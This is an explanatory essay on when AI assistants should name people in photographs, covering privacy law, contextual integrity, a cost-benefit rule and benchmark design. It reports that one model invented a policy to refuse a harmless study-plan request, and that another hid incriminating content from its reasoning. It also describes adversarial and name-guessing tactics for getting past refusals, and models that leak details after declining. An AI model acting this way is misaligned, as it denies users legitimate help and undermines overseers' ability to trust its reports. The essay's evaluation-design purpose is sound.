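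Whether a user commits harassment depends on what they do after identifying someone. In England and Wales, harassment requires a course of conduct, which for a single victim means at least two occasions. One search would not be enough, but repeatedly following the person home could be. Since 2024, Illinois has allowed doxing victims to sue anyone who publishes their identifying information in order to harm or harass them, if serious enough harm results. That law applies equally whether the name came from a face or a tattoo.

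It is much less clear whether the AI company would share responsibility for the user's harassment. Texas's 2025 AI law protects a company from liability when someone else uses its system to violate that law, but not when they violate other laws. No court appears to have decided whether a company is liable when its assistant correctly names a stranger for a user who then stalks that person.

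## When to refuse, hedge or help

The law settles few of these cases, so AI companies have to decide when an assistant should name someone in a picture. An assistant could name nobody, name only public figures, or say whatever a well-informed person could say from public information. It could also judge each answer by its effect on the people involved. Under that last approach, naming someone from a tattoo counts the same as naming them from their face.

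### Name nobody

OpenAI came close to this position with GPT-4V in 2023. It reported that it could make the model refuse more than 98% of requests to identify a person, and could lower the model's accuracy at naming people to 0%.

The best argument for a flat ban is that it needs almost no judgement. The assistant doesn't have to decide how famous someone is, how likely the name is to be right or whether the user is telling the truth, and it could easily get any of these wrong. A stalker can't get around the ban by claiming that the person is a cousin. The ban also protects the person the user wants to identify, who isn't in the conversation and so can't object.

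But a flat ban on identifying people in images would block many useful answers, such as who is in a news picture, a film poster or a history book. Blind users lose the most when an assistant won't answer. Read literally, the ban would even stop an assistant from reading out a caption that names someone.

Refusing also protects the man in the work jacket less than it seems to, because a user can try another assistant. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 consistently refused tasks that involved re-identifying someone or reasoning from clues to an identity. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often, and most open models refused only occasionally. A refusal will stop someone who is mildly curious, but a determined stalker has the most reason to upload the picture somewhere else.

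### Name only public figures

People who find it absurd that an assistant won't name a president at a rally hold this position, and OpenAI's privacy rule tends in the same direction. It also has a practical advantage, because assistants recognise much-photographed people best and so would mostly name people when the name is likely to be right and does little harm.

The tester who ran the small 2026 pilot on Claude proposed a version based on the picture instead of the person's fame. The assistant could identify someone if the image clearly came from a public event or public media. It would not search for a name without such a setting, or if the request suggested surveillance or harassment. This works well for a politician in a hospital waiting room, but less well for a football crowd, where thousands of private people are at a public event. The rule would also need to require that the person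 is there in a public role.

An exception for public figures is also circular, because the assistant can't tell whether someone in a picture is famous until it has identified them. It will therefore misidentify a stranger who looks like a footballer as that footballer.

Two of OpenAI's examples suggest that why information became available, and who was meant to have it, is a better guide than fame to whether people mind giving out their names. In one, a user asks for a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a mistake. The agents need not be famous, but they advertise their names to attract customers. In the other, a user asks for the home addresses of everyone who works at a company, and the model must decline even if the addresses have leaked online.

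### Say what anyone could know

The case for answering freely starts with the man having walked down a street with his sleeves up. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, calls this the "knock-down" argument and rejects it, though she first sets it out fairly. The argument is that someone who walks through town in a red sweater has shown it to everybody, so she can't expect people to look away, forget it or keep quiet about it, and that forcing them to would restrict their freedom to look and speak.

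Several philosophers who defend privacy accept that it has limits. Jeffrey Reiman thought that people need privacy to form a sense of self, but conceded that the right to privacy includes no "right never to be seen even on a crowded street". Charles Fried limited the right to a small area of intimate or sensitive information. William Parent went further, holding that information is no longer private once it appears in a newspaper or another public document.

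American judges have reasoned similarly. In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), the Supreme Court let police search rubbish a man had put out for collection. In *United States v. Scott* (1992), an appeals court let tax agents piece together documents the owner had shredded into strips 5/32 of an inch wide.

On this view, an assistant that names the man from his tattoo does only what a well-informed bystander could do. His neighbours know his name, and a tattoo artist has posted a picture of his arm. Refusing mainly disadvantages people who lack the time or skill to search for themselves.

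Nissenbaum replies that the bystander in this argument never existed. She quotes a detective novel in which a murder suspect says he was jogging in Central Park. Asked for witnesses, he answers "Hundreds", but he has no alibi because none of them knew or noticed who he was. Most people count on being, like him, "seen by hundreds, noticed by none" when they go out. No real bystander could identify everyone in a city of a million by their forearms, but an assistant with web search comes closer to doing so each year.

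She also objects to aggregation, the combining of scattered facts. One person sees a tall, blond man in a blue polo shirt, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth sees him at a march for gay rights. Each learns little, but a name lets someone combine their observations into a file on him. A name can therefore matter even when everyone on the street already knew it.

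A correct answer from public records can also lead to someone's death. The man who murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer had traced her through drivers' records, and public anger over the murder helped bring about a federal law restricting the sale of such records. The records were lawful and accurate, so the knock-down argument would not have justified withholding them.

### Judge by what the answer does

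Nissenbaum proposed a different test, which she calls contextual integrity. Every setting has norms about what information people share there and where it may go next. Patients tell doctors about their health, and borrowers tell banks about their income, but neither expects the information to reach an employer. Sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from, whether or not the information was secret.

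Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, distinguishes norms of appropriateness, which concern what information people may properly reveal or ask for in a setting, from norms of distribution, which concern whether someone may pass that information on. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that public surveillance violates privacy because it breaks such norms.

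Passers-by on a street may look at the man's tattoo, remember it and mention it to a friend. Social norms don't entitle them to his name, and Nissenbaum observes that people may resent a stranger who simply asks for it in a public square. If an assistant finds the name on a tattoo artist's page and gives it to whoever photographed him, it moves the name from one setting to another. It does the same if it recognises his face. Sharing a minister's name is already appropriate at a press conference, so this test allows most of what an exception for public figures would.

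The test also explains why "it's already public" often fails to persuade people. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* discusses a study that used publicity to make Americans feel proud or ashamed of their voting record. Anyone in the United States can look up who voted, but many people still think it's wrong to publish the names in a newspaper.

One serious objection is that norms change with technology. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), a police officer in a helicopter spotted what he took for marijuana in a greenhouse. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that people can't expect privacy from heights at which the public regularly flies. If millions of people start using assistants to name strangers, someone could argue that people can't expect anonymity on the street either. Nissenbaum anticipates this objection and answers that some norms protect more than habit. She draws on James Rachels, who argued that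 people need to control who knows what about them to have different kinds of relationships. For example, a woman may march openly for gay rights in San Francisco but keep her sexuality from her family in Sacramento.

Nissenbaum also admits that she has no ready theory of which norms belong to which setting. Nissenbaum (2007) presents contextual integrity as a framework for evaluating flows of information, not as a full definition of privacy. People who accept the framework can still disagree about identifying a masked policeman. An assistant may also misjudge the setting, because it sees only one picture and a short question.

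A company that adopted this position would also have to check everything the user can see. In the 2026 pilot, Claude withheld two names from its replies, but the user could read both in the reasoning displayed beside those replies.

Even so, this is the most defensible of the four positions, because the harms in the documented cases came from the name and what people did with it. The position needs a way to weigh a likely benefit against a possible harm.

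### A simple decision rule

Let p be the chance that the name is right, B the benefit of a right name, D the harm that a right name does to the person in the picture, and C the cost of a wrong name. Giving no name counts as zero. Naming then pays only if

p(B − D) > (1 − p)C

The left side is the expected gain from being right, and the right side is the expected loss from being wrong. If B is larger than D, the condition becomes

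p > C / (B − D + C)

When D is zero and B is one, this threshold is the same as in the earlier example of a model that loses points for wrong guesses. The new term, D, adds a penalty for correct answers.

| Benefit (B) | Harm of a right name (D) | Cost of a wrong name (C) | Naming pays only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 99% |
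| 1 | 1 or more | any | No accuracy is enough |

The last row matters most for the design of assistants. More accurate matching changes only p. It doesn't help when D is at least as large as B, because the harm then comes from correct identifications.

The rule also applies to the name picked from twenty candidates, which had a 5% chance of being right. Even if a right name did no harm, B would have to be more than 19 times C to justify giving the name. That is hard to imagine when the user is just curious about a stranger.

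Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and the numbers in the table are only illustrations. But they can help two people who disagree about a request find out whether they disagree about the odds, the benefit or the harm.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula doesn't account for consent. If the man has told a friend that she may use an assistant to find him in group photographs, his permission is a reason to name him to her, whatever the formula's result. If he has asked not to be named, a low estimate of D doesn't make it right to name him.

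It also ignores who gains and who loses. The user usually gets B, while the man in the picture bears D and most of C. Adding up benefits across many people can make this worse. Suppose a video of a woman crying at an airport spreads online, and a million viewers would each get a little satisfaction from knowing her name. Their combined satisfaction might exceed the harm to her, but anyone who thinks she has a right to be left alone will deny that this justifies identifying her.

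Nissenbaum noticed a related problem with any kind of balancing. Each piece of information from public places looks harmless on its own, so even a minor competing interest outweighs privacy in public every time. An assistant that estimated D one photograph at a time would repeat this error, because the damage may come only when the same name connects ten photographs.

The assistant also usually can't know the user's purpose, so in practice it has to choose one policy for everyone who might send the same picture with the same question. Suppose 1,000 users ask for the name of a stranger on a train. For 999 of them, the answer satisfies curiosity, a benefit of one unit each. The last one wants to follow the stranger home, which would do 2,000 units of harm. The average benefit (B) is about 1 and the average harm (D) is 2, so the assistant should decline all 1,000 requests, even though nearly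 all of them are innocent.

For these reasons, the rule works best as a minimum condition. The assistant should not give a name that fails it, and may need to withhold even a name that passes.

### Eight requests

The table applies the rule to eight requests, with rough judgements in place of numbers.

| Request | Chance that the name is right | Harm of a right name | Cost of a wrong name | Response |
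|---|---|---|---|---|
| An actor in a film still | High | Almost none | Low | Name the actor |
| A footballer known by his tattoos | High in a match, tiny in a close-up | Low in a match | Low to moderate | Name him in a match; otherwise discuss the design |
| A stranger on a train | Low | High | High | Decline |
| A suspect in a viral clip | Low | High | Very high | Decline and suggest the police |
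| A masked officer | Low | High | Very high | Read out visible names and numbers, but don't guess |
| A blind user's friend | High, with labelled pictures to compare | Almost none | Moderate | Give the likeliest friend and the reason |
| The style of a tattoo | No name needed | None | None | Answer |
| An unidentified body | Low from the picture alone | Low | Very high | Describe it and suggest the police |

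The studio publishes a film actor's name in the credits, and actors generally want people to know it. In a film still, the costume and set may also show which film it is, which makes a wrong name less likely. These reasons don't extend to a picture of the same actor collecting her children from school.

In the earlier example, 300 fans had copied a footballer's tattoo, so a close-up of the arm showed the real player about once in 300 times. Even if a wrong name did only a tenth as much harm as a right one did good, p would have to exceed 9% to justify naming him. The assistant can still say that the design matches the one on the player's forearm and that many fans have copied it, since this doesn't identify the person in the picture.

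A user may have a good reason to ask who a stranger on a train is, such as a wallet left on a seat, but most good reasons don't require a name. The train company can return the wallet, and if the stranger frightened the user, the police can use a description. OpenAI similarly says its model should offer safety steps and suggest calling the emergency services when a user sees someone lingering outside the house at night.

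If a user asks who a suspect in a video is, the assistant can report a name the police have announced and say where it comes from. It should not say whether the suspect's build fits the man in the clip, because users would take that as confirmation. Internet users have already misidentified a missing student, Sunil Tripathi, as a suspect after comparing him with a blurry picture.

**The masked officer** is the hardest of the eight cases. An officer on duty uses the power of the state, so the public has a strong interest in holding him to account. Many police forces require officers to display a name or number, so reading one out from a uniform respects the norms of the setting. Guessing from his build or a tattoo on his wrist is riskier, because a mask leaves little else to check the guess against, and a wrong guess can harm someone uninvolved, as it did the man wrongly linked to the Minneapolis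 shooting. A complaint that gives the agency, vehicle, time and place can achieve much of what a name would, with less danger to the officer's family, but only if an oversight body is willing to act. Where none is, the case for naming him is stronger, though a journalist who can verify the name is better placed to decide than an assistant.

In the case of the friend, the user has supplied pictures of everyone who might be in the photograph, so the assistant has only a few people to compare. A wrong name could embarrass the user, who can't check it by looking, so the assistant should give its reasons.

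**The tattoo's style.** The only likely mistake here is refusing because the image shows skin. The assistant should still avoid running a reverse image search for the design, which could bring up a captioned picture of the wearer, whom the artist never asked about.

### Three replies

These replies show how an assistant might refuse, hedge and help. To a user who asks for the name of the woman on the train:

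> "I don't name strangers in photographs, whether by a face, a tattoo or anything else, so I haven't tried to work out who she is. If she left something behind, the train company's lost property office can take it. If something about her worried you, I can help you write a description for the police."

This reply doesn't accuse the user of anything or demand a reason, and it offers help for two likely purposes.

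To a blind user who has supplied labelled pictures of four friends and asks which of them is by the lake:

> "This is probably Sam. He is the only one of the four with a swallow tattooed on his left hand, and there is one in this photo. His face is turned away, so I could be wrong. You could ask him whether he was at the lake."

The hedge works here because the user can find out the answer with one message, and nobody is likely to suffer in the meantime.

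To the tattoo artist:

> "This is American traditional work, with thick black outlines, solid blocks of red and green, and little shading. An anchor with a rope is one of its standard designs. Searching for 'American traditional flash' should bring up sheets of similar ones."

This answers the whole question, and a warning about privacy would add nothing.

### How a tattoo gave Rita Roberts her name back

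On 3 June 1992, the body of a woman who had been violently killed was found caught against a grate in the Groot Schijn, a river in Antwerp. Her most striking feature was a tattoo of a flower with "R'Nick" written underneath. According to *BE02*, INTERPOL's page on the case, Belgian investigators exhausted every lead and came to suspect that she was from another country.

Rita Roberts remained unidentified for three decades. Belgian police's *Rita Roberts* records that on 10 May 2023 the Belgian, Dutch and German police and Interpol launched Operation Identify Me, a public appeal about 22 women and girls found dead in the three countries. Interpol's *Identify Me* reports that a family got in touch two days later. A relative in the United Kingdom had recognised her tattoo on the news.

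The police treated this as a lead to check. In an email, the relative had named Rita Roberts, who moved from Cardiff to Antwerp in February 1992. The Brussels Times' *Body of British woman found in Belgian river in 1992 identified* adds that her last postcard home was stamped 6 May, four weeks before the body was found. Investigators also had the inscription, photographs and other information. The city and the date were useful because they did not depend on the tattoo, which had led to the name. In November 2023, the authorities announced in INTERPOL's *UK woman murdered in Belgium identified after international appeal* that they had formally identified the body as Roberts, who was 31 when she died.

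Unlike a user searching for a person by their tattoo, the police published the tattoo and waited for someone who already knew the woman's name, so nobody had to examine the tattoos of living strangers. Identifying her did little harm to anyone, except perhaps her killer, and her family finally learned what had happened to her.

Checking also makes weak leads more useful. Suppose that following up a wrong name takes the police a few hours, and that this loss is one-fiftieth as large as the benefit of finding the right name. With D at zero, a name is then worth pursuing if p is above about 2%. A name with a one-in-twenty chance of being right, which an assistant should keep from a curious user, would therefore be useful to these investigators if they checked it before calling a family.

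If a user uploads a picture from such an appeal, the assistant can describe the tattoo, copy its lettering exactly, suggest what it might stand for and give the police hotline number. It should not name the person, because if the name is wrong, a family might read online that their daughter is dead.

Tattoos won't solve most of these cases. INTERPOL's *Tip-off leads to identification of German woman in Dutch cold case* describes two later successes in the same campaign, one from a tip-off and the other, in 2025, from fingerprints that Paraguay matched against its own records.

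### When a hedge fails

OpenAI lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, such as damaging misinformation about a person that social media may amplify. Expressing uncertainty helps the user who reads the reply, but people who repeat a name often leave the uncertainty out.

Suppose a wrong name does 9 units of harm if people take it as fact, but only 1 if they know it is a guess and check it first. Under the rule, with B at 1 and D at 0, a hedged name for a user who keeps it to herself needs to be more than 50% likely to be right. If the name instead passes through three people, each of whom drops the warning half the time, the warning remains in only one case out of eight. The expected harm of a wrong name is then (1/8 × 1) + (7/8 × 9) = 8, and the threshold rises to 89%, almost the same as the 90% for a name given with no warning.

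Hedging is therefore reasonable when the user can easily check the answer and has little reason to pass it on, as with the friend by the lake. It is a poor choice for the suspect in a viral clip, because the user probably wants to post the name. Adding a percentage doesn't solve this, because "There is a 5% chance that this is Daniel" still names Daniel, and a screenshot can cut off the first half of the sentence.

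An assistant can express the same doubt without naming anyone. For example, it could say, "About twenty adults in this city would fit, and nothing in the picture shows which of them this is." The user learns how weak the evidence is, and nobody is given a target. Unlike a hedged name, this answer also avoids the harm of identifying the person correctly.

### Cannot or will not

An assistant may fail to name someone because it doesn't know who they are or because a rule forbids it to answer. It should truthfully say which reason applies, as far as it can tell, because users will act on what it says. Suppose a woman who is hiding from a former partner uploads a picture of her own tattoo to find out whether an assistant could trace her. If it says it can't identify people when it only declines to, she may decide the picture is safe to post.

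An assistant also does harm when it implies that it is withholding a name it doesn't know. If it says "I'm not allowed to tell you who this is," the user may waste an evening trying to trick it into revealing the name, and may eventually get an invented one.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks a good answer first, followed by a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie and, last, revealing confidential information. But it also tells the model to answer "as if it did not know the information" when a straight answer would break certain top-level rules. The privacy rule is also top-level, so a model could read this as permission to feign ignorance about a face or tattoo. That would usually be a mistake, since a plain refusal protects the person just as well. OpenAI has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention a new section from August called "Be clear about capabilities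 and limits".

Anthropic has moved away from the pretence in its face-blind prompt, at least in its written guidance. Its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, lets Claude keep its reasons for not helping private but requires it to be open about the fact that it isn't helping. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage, which compares Claude to a "transparent conscientious objector". Another passage, quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, says that people need to be able to trust what an AI tells them about itself as well as about the world. Keeping reasons private is sometimes sensible, but with photographs an assistant can easily give a short reason, which lets the user know whether a better picture would help.

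A careless assistant can reveal a stranger's name by answering guesses honestly. Suppose a user asks of a stranger's picture, "Is it Daniel?", and then tries other names. If the assistant says no to the wrong names and refuses to answer only at the right one, the refusal confirms it. OpenAI discusses the same trick for secret instructions, and approves of a refusal that the model would have given whether or not the guess was right. For strangers, an assistant can do this by declining before it tries to identify anyone, so that it can truthfully say "I haven't tried to work out who this is" without giving anything away.

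This only works if the assistant really hasn't tried, so the company has to stop the search as well as the reply. A model also can't always tell why it has no name to give, as Claude's inconsistent explanations in the 2026 pilot suggest. When it doesn't know why, it can still say whether it searched, what it could read in the picture, and that it won't offer a name.

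## How to test an assistant on these requests

Companies and researchers have measured how often assistants refuse to identify people, but a refusal count doesn't show whether the assistant refused the right requests. No published test seems to test tattoos or build separately from the face. A better test would change one clue at a time in the same picture, and count wrong names, needless refusals and proper refusals.

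### OpenAI's refusal scores

In 2023, OpenAI measured how often GPT-4V refused to identify people and how often it picked the right answer from five options. Random guessing would have scored 20% on the second measure, so the 0% that OpenAI reported suggests that the model had stopped answering. It doesn't show that the model couldn't recognise anyone. The celebrity pictures came from two public collections of face photographs, CelebA and Celebrity Faces in the Wild.

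In April 2025, OpenAI published scores for three later models in the system card, or safety report, that it released with o3 and o4-mini. "Adversarial" requests are designed to get around a refusal, and a score of 1 means the model handled every request as OpenAI wanted.

| Test | o1 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a person, ordinary requests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identifying a person, adversarial requests | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
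| Ungrounded inference, ordinary requests | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial requests | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

On adversarial requests, o1 failed about one time in four and o3 one time in twenty. OpenAI had trained these models to refuse any request to identify a person from an image, so naming a president at a rally would presumably have counted as a failure. OpenAI did not report the number of requests or whether the models could search the web during the test.

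OpenAI (2024) also measured over-refusal with images in its system card for o1. GPT-4o answered only 48% of the harmless requests, while o1 answered 96%. On the harmful requests, GPT-4o responded safely 99% of the time and o1 96%. A test with only harmful requests would have favored GPT-4o, even though it refused about half of the harmless ones. OpenAI's test covered prohibited content in general, so it doesn't show how often either model refused to describe a person.

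### Newer system cards

The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no test of identifying people. It reuses image tests that OpenAI created for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. Those tests cover hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. OpenAI may still test identification privately.

The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, list no such test either. The closest is a set of simulated conversations about tracking and surveillance, in which the model did worse than its predecessor when it ran without a system prompt. Anthropic also reports that the model refused 0% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects over a direct connection and 0.34% in the Claude app. Those requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, so the low rates are encouraging but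 are weak evidence of how often the model refuses harmless requests about photographs of people.

### Tests by outside researchers

*Safe-LLaVA* (2025) introduced PRISM, one of several privacy benchmarks for models that read images. PRISM checks whether a model refuses questions about people's biometric traits and whether it mentions such traits unasked. According to a supplement to *Safe-LLaVA*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 2.4% of the questions about soft traits and 8.6% of those about hard traits. These low refusal rates are not clearly bad, because blind users have asked for descriptions of people's visible features.

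*PII-VisBench* (Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues, 2026) groups 200 people by how much information about them is online and uses 4,000 questions to test how well models protect them. This grouping is useful because fame affects both whether a model can name someone and whether it should.

The same model can also refuse at very different rates depending on its reasoning effort and the language of the request. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused 30% of their reasoning tasks at low effort, 50% at medium and 68% at high. At medium effort, it refused 43% of the tasks in English and 56% in Chinese. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, refused 8% in English and 28% in Chinese. A single refusal rate for GPT-5 is therefore hard to interpret without the language and effort setting.

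None of these benchmarks changes a person's tattoos or build while keeping the rest of the picture the same. Mandela-Bench comes closest, but it replaced famous people's faces and left all the other clues in place.

### Why a refusal rate misleads

An assistant can get a perfect refusal rate by refusing every request. *PrivMark* (2026) shows this with ImageProtector, a tool that subtly alters a photograph so that models won't reveal private details about it. The tool suppressed biometric details well, but models' accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions about the altered photographs fell to between 27% and 49%.

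*PrivMark* therefore combines privacy and usefulness in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For a privacy score P and a usefulness score U, it is

2PU / (P + U)

A model that scores 95% on privacy and 30% on usefulness gets a combined score of about 46%, while one that scores 75% on both gets 75%. This combined score is a better measure than the number of refusals, but it still treats harmless and dangerous wrong answers alike.

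Refusals are also hard to count accurately. The software in *Multi-PA* (2024) searches for phrases such as "sorry", "cannot" and "please note". It would count "Please note that I could be wrong, but this is Daniel Reed" as a refusal, even though the reply names someone. *VisualLeakBench* (2026) avoids this problem by first checking whether the answer contains private information, because some models reveal it and then add a warning.

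A model can also refuse the question as worded but still reveal the answer. Anthropic saw this in its tests of Mythos 5.1 on illegal drugs, where the model sometimes declined the explicit request and then gave closely related practical details. With a photograph, a model might decline to name the man in the work jacket but tell the user which firm's staff page to look at. It might also put his name in a search query or in visible reasoning, where a test that checks only the final reply would miss it.

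Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. GPT-4o scored 56% overall on Sun and colleagues' reasoning tasks, but 92% on those it answered. Asking GPT-5 to link the evidence step by step raised its overall score slightly, from 52% to 57%, which shows that the wording of a request can affect how much a model reveals.

### Changing one clue at a time

A better test would use eight versions of each photograph, covering every combination of face visible or hidden, tattoo present or removed, and surroundings included or cropped out. If the model names the person when the tattoo is visible and stops when only the tattoo is removed, the identification depended on the tattoo. If it still names the person without the tattoo but stops when the face is hidden, it was probably using the face, whatever reason it gave. The small 2026 pilot on Claude could not distinguish these cases.

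In a hypothetical example, the test includes 40 public figures known for their tattoos. With their faces hidden and the surroundings cropped out, the model correctly names 14 of them when the tattoos are visible and two when they are not. The tattoos raise its success rate by 30 percentage points.

Because the pictures come in pairs, researchers can check whether this is luck by looking only at the pairs where the result changed. Suppose the model gave the right name only with the tattoo in 13 pairs, and only without it in one. If the tattoo made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1, in either direction, would happen about 0.2% of the time.

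Jin, Li and Sun (2026) edited pictures in a similar way in *VeilLens*. They used a model to find the clues in a photograph that reveal private facts, edited out the ones the user chose, and checked what a model could still infer. That final check matters here too, because an editor may remove a tattoo from a man's arm and miss its reflection in a window.

Editing a picture can also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the clue. *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared a model's answers to original pictures with its answers to edited versions, and found an average similarity of 75% for blurring and 74% for masking. Some of that change was intended, but a model may also respond to a grey box as a sign that something is being hidden. Each set should therefore include a control version with an equally large edit to something irrelevant,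 such as a patch of wall.

Build is harder to edit out of a photo than a tattoo, because an edited body may look wrong. Volunteers can instead pose twice, once in fitted clothes and once in a loose coat that hides their shape. They can also roll down their sleeves and turn their backs, so the photos need no editing.

### Whom to show and what to ask

The test needs three groups of people because no single group can measure everything.

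| Group | What it measures | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures | Whether the model names people when it should | It may remember the exact photograph |
| Consenting volunteers | Whether it exposes private people | Recruiting them is slow |
| Invented people | How often it makes up a name | A web search has nothing true to find |

Any name the assistant gives an invented person is wrong, so invented people are particularly useful for measuring guessing. To test searching as well, researchers can write web pages about these people and put the pages on a private copy of the web that only the test model can reach. The model could then use a tattoo to find a captioned picture without exposing anyone real.

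A test should include requests other than "Who is this?" For the same picture, it can also ask the assistant to describe the man, explain his tattoo's style, read his badge or say which of four labelled friends he is. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) pairs appropriate cases with inappropriate ones, which several earlier privacy benchmarks did not do. Pairing makes it harder for a model to score well by giving the same response to every picture that shows skin.

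Some tests should last several turns. A user might first ask about the tattoo, then claim that the man is a cousin, then suggest one name after another. Anthropic's simulated conversations are a useful model. Its experts wrote a persona, aims and tactics for each user, and another Claude model played that user. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation, which a test with one question per conversation can't detect.

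Researchers should run every request with and without web search, because a model without search may fail to name a volunteer only because it doesn't know who they are. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found that an agent with full internet access could identify users of the discussion site Hacker News from their pseudonymous posts and profiles with high precision. The same work would take a human investigator hours. Their agent worked from text, but an assistant could extract a few facts from a photograph and search in the same way.

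The test should cover both the app and the direct connection. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled 94.67% of harmful requests safely, compared with 99.53% in Anthropic's app. The rate in another company's product may be closer to the lower figure.

### Scoring each answer

Before the test, several people should independently decide whether naming the person would be appropriate in each case, perhaps using the earlier rule that weighs the benefit of a right name against the harm. They will disagree about some cases, such as the masked officer, and the results for those should appear separately. Each answer then falls into one of these categories:

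| The assistant | Naming is appropriate | Naming is not appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right name | Right name | Exposure |
| Gives a wrong name | Wrong name | Wrong name |
| Declines | Over-refusal, if the picture supports a name | Correct refusal |

A name counts as exposure wherever the user can see it, including in the assistant's reasoning and search queries. A partial answer that gives an employer and a job title needs another check. Someone who hasn't seen the photograph can spend ten minutes searching with the assistant's answer, and if they find the person in it, the answer also counts as exposure.

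### One hundred requests

Suppose three assistants receive the same 100 requests to name the person in a picture. In 60, the picture contains enough evidence to identify the person, and the assistant should name them. The other 40 show strangers. The first assistant always refuses, the second always guesses, and the third chooses when to answer and makes some mistakes.

| Result | Always refuses | Always guesses | Chooses |
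|---|---|---|---|
| Right names | 0 | 54 | 45 |
| Wrong names | 0 | 44 | 5 |
| Strangers correctly named | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Over-refusals | 60 | 0 | 13 |
| Correct refusals | 40 | 0 | 37 |

As in the earlier guessing example, a right name earns one point and a wrong one loses c points. To keep the example simple, correctly naming a stranger also loses c points. The guesser then scores 54 − 46c and the chooser 45 − 5c.

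| Cost of a wrong name (c) | Always refuses | Always guesses | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **54** | 45 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | **40** |
| 5 | 0 | −176 | **20** |
| 20 | **0** | −866 | −55 |

The guesser scores best only if c is below about 0.22. The chooser scores best between 0.22 and 9, and refusing every request scores best above 9. Someone who thinks one wrong accusation cancels out twenty useful answers (c = 20) should therefore prefer the assistant that never names anyone, at least until the chooser improves. Three of the chooser's five wrong names were given to strangers. If it had declined those three requests, it would have remained the best option up to c = 22.5.

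The mix of requests matters as much as c. If 90 of the 100 pictures showed strangers and the chooser made mistakes at the same rates, it would do better than always refusing only when c was below about 1.1. A company should therefore match the test's mix to the requests its users make, or publish the results for each group so readers can apply their own mix.

The ranking of real models can also change with the penalty for wrong answers. On PersonQA, OpenAI's text-only test of public facts about people, o3 was right 59% of the time and made up answers 33% of the time, while o1 was right 47% of the time and made up answers 16% of the time. If both percentages are shares of all the questions, o3 scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty. When each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, o1 leads by 31 points to 26 per 100 questions.

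A sample of 100 is also small. The chooser named 3 of 40 strangers, or 7.5%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 3% to 20%. This interval is a standard range for the true rate, and *VisualLeakBench* uses it too. Even an assistant that named none of 100 strangers could have a true rate of about 3%. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers should repeat each request.

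### Checking stated confidence

If an assistant says it is 90% sure of each of 20 names and 12 are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Suppose it also gives 30 names at 60% confidence and gets 18 right, so there is no gap in that group. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

(20/50 × 0.30) + (30/50 × 0) = 0.12

The Brier score measures the error in each answer instead. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the name was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. For the first 20 names, the assistant scores 0.33. If it had given the same names but said 60% each time, it would have scored 0.24.

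Many assistants say "probably" instead of giving a number. Researchers can ask the assistant for a percentage, or ask readers what probability the word conveys to them. The second method is more relevant because users act on how they understand the answer.

An assistant that names every stranger with 5% confidence and is right one time in twenty is perfectly calibrated. Testers should therefore score calibration separately, so that a good calibration score can't make up for wrong names or exposed identities.

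### Checking the reason for a refusal

Matched pictures can also show whether an assistant is honest about why it refused. If it says it can't recognise a politician but names her from the same photograph when the user words the question differently, its first answer was probably false. If it says it hasn't tried to identify someone, the search log should contain no attempt.

Some false reasons for refusing are mistakes about the rules. OpenAI used a monitoring model to look for deception in about 102,000 of its o1 models' responses to text prompts. The monitor flagged 91 of them (0.09%) as cases where the model invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, the model treated helping with a study plan for a university application as cheating, and replied only that it couldn't help. The rate could be much higher for photographs of people, where the real rules are less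 clear.

Search logs are better evidence of what an assistant did than its written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor could, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI also warns that a model's awareness of being tested limits what OpenAI's alignment tests show, so test pictures should look like ordinary phone photographs and the requests should read like ordinary users' requests.

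### Protecting the people in the test

A test set for checking whether assistants expose people can also expose the people in its pictures. *Privacy-Aware Visual Language Models* (2024) describes a dataset meant to include only pictures that someone could trace to an individual. This makes the test more realistic but a leak more dangerous. The earlier Biv-Priv dataset used staged props and only 26 people, which limited its variety and realism.

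Sun and colleagues avoided much of this problem by inventing their 40 people. About 80% of the pictures for their simpler tasks came from public datasets that allow research use. But a dataset's publisher can allow research use without the consent of the people pictured, as happened with the prisoners in NIST's tattoo collection.

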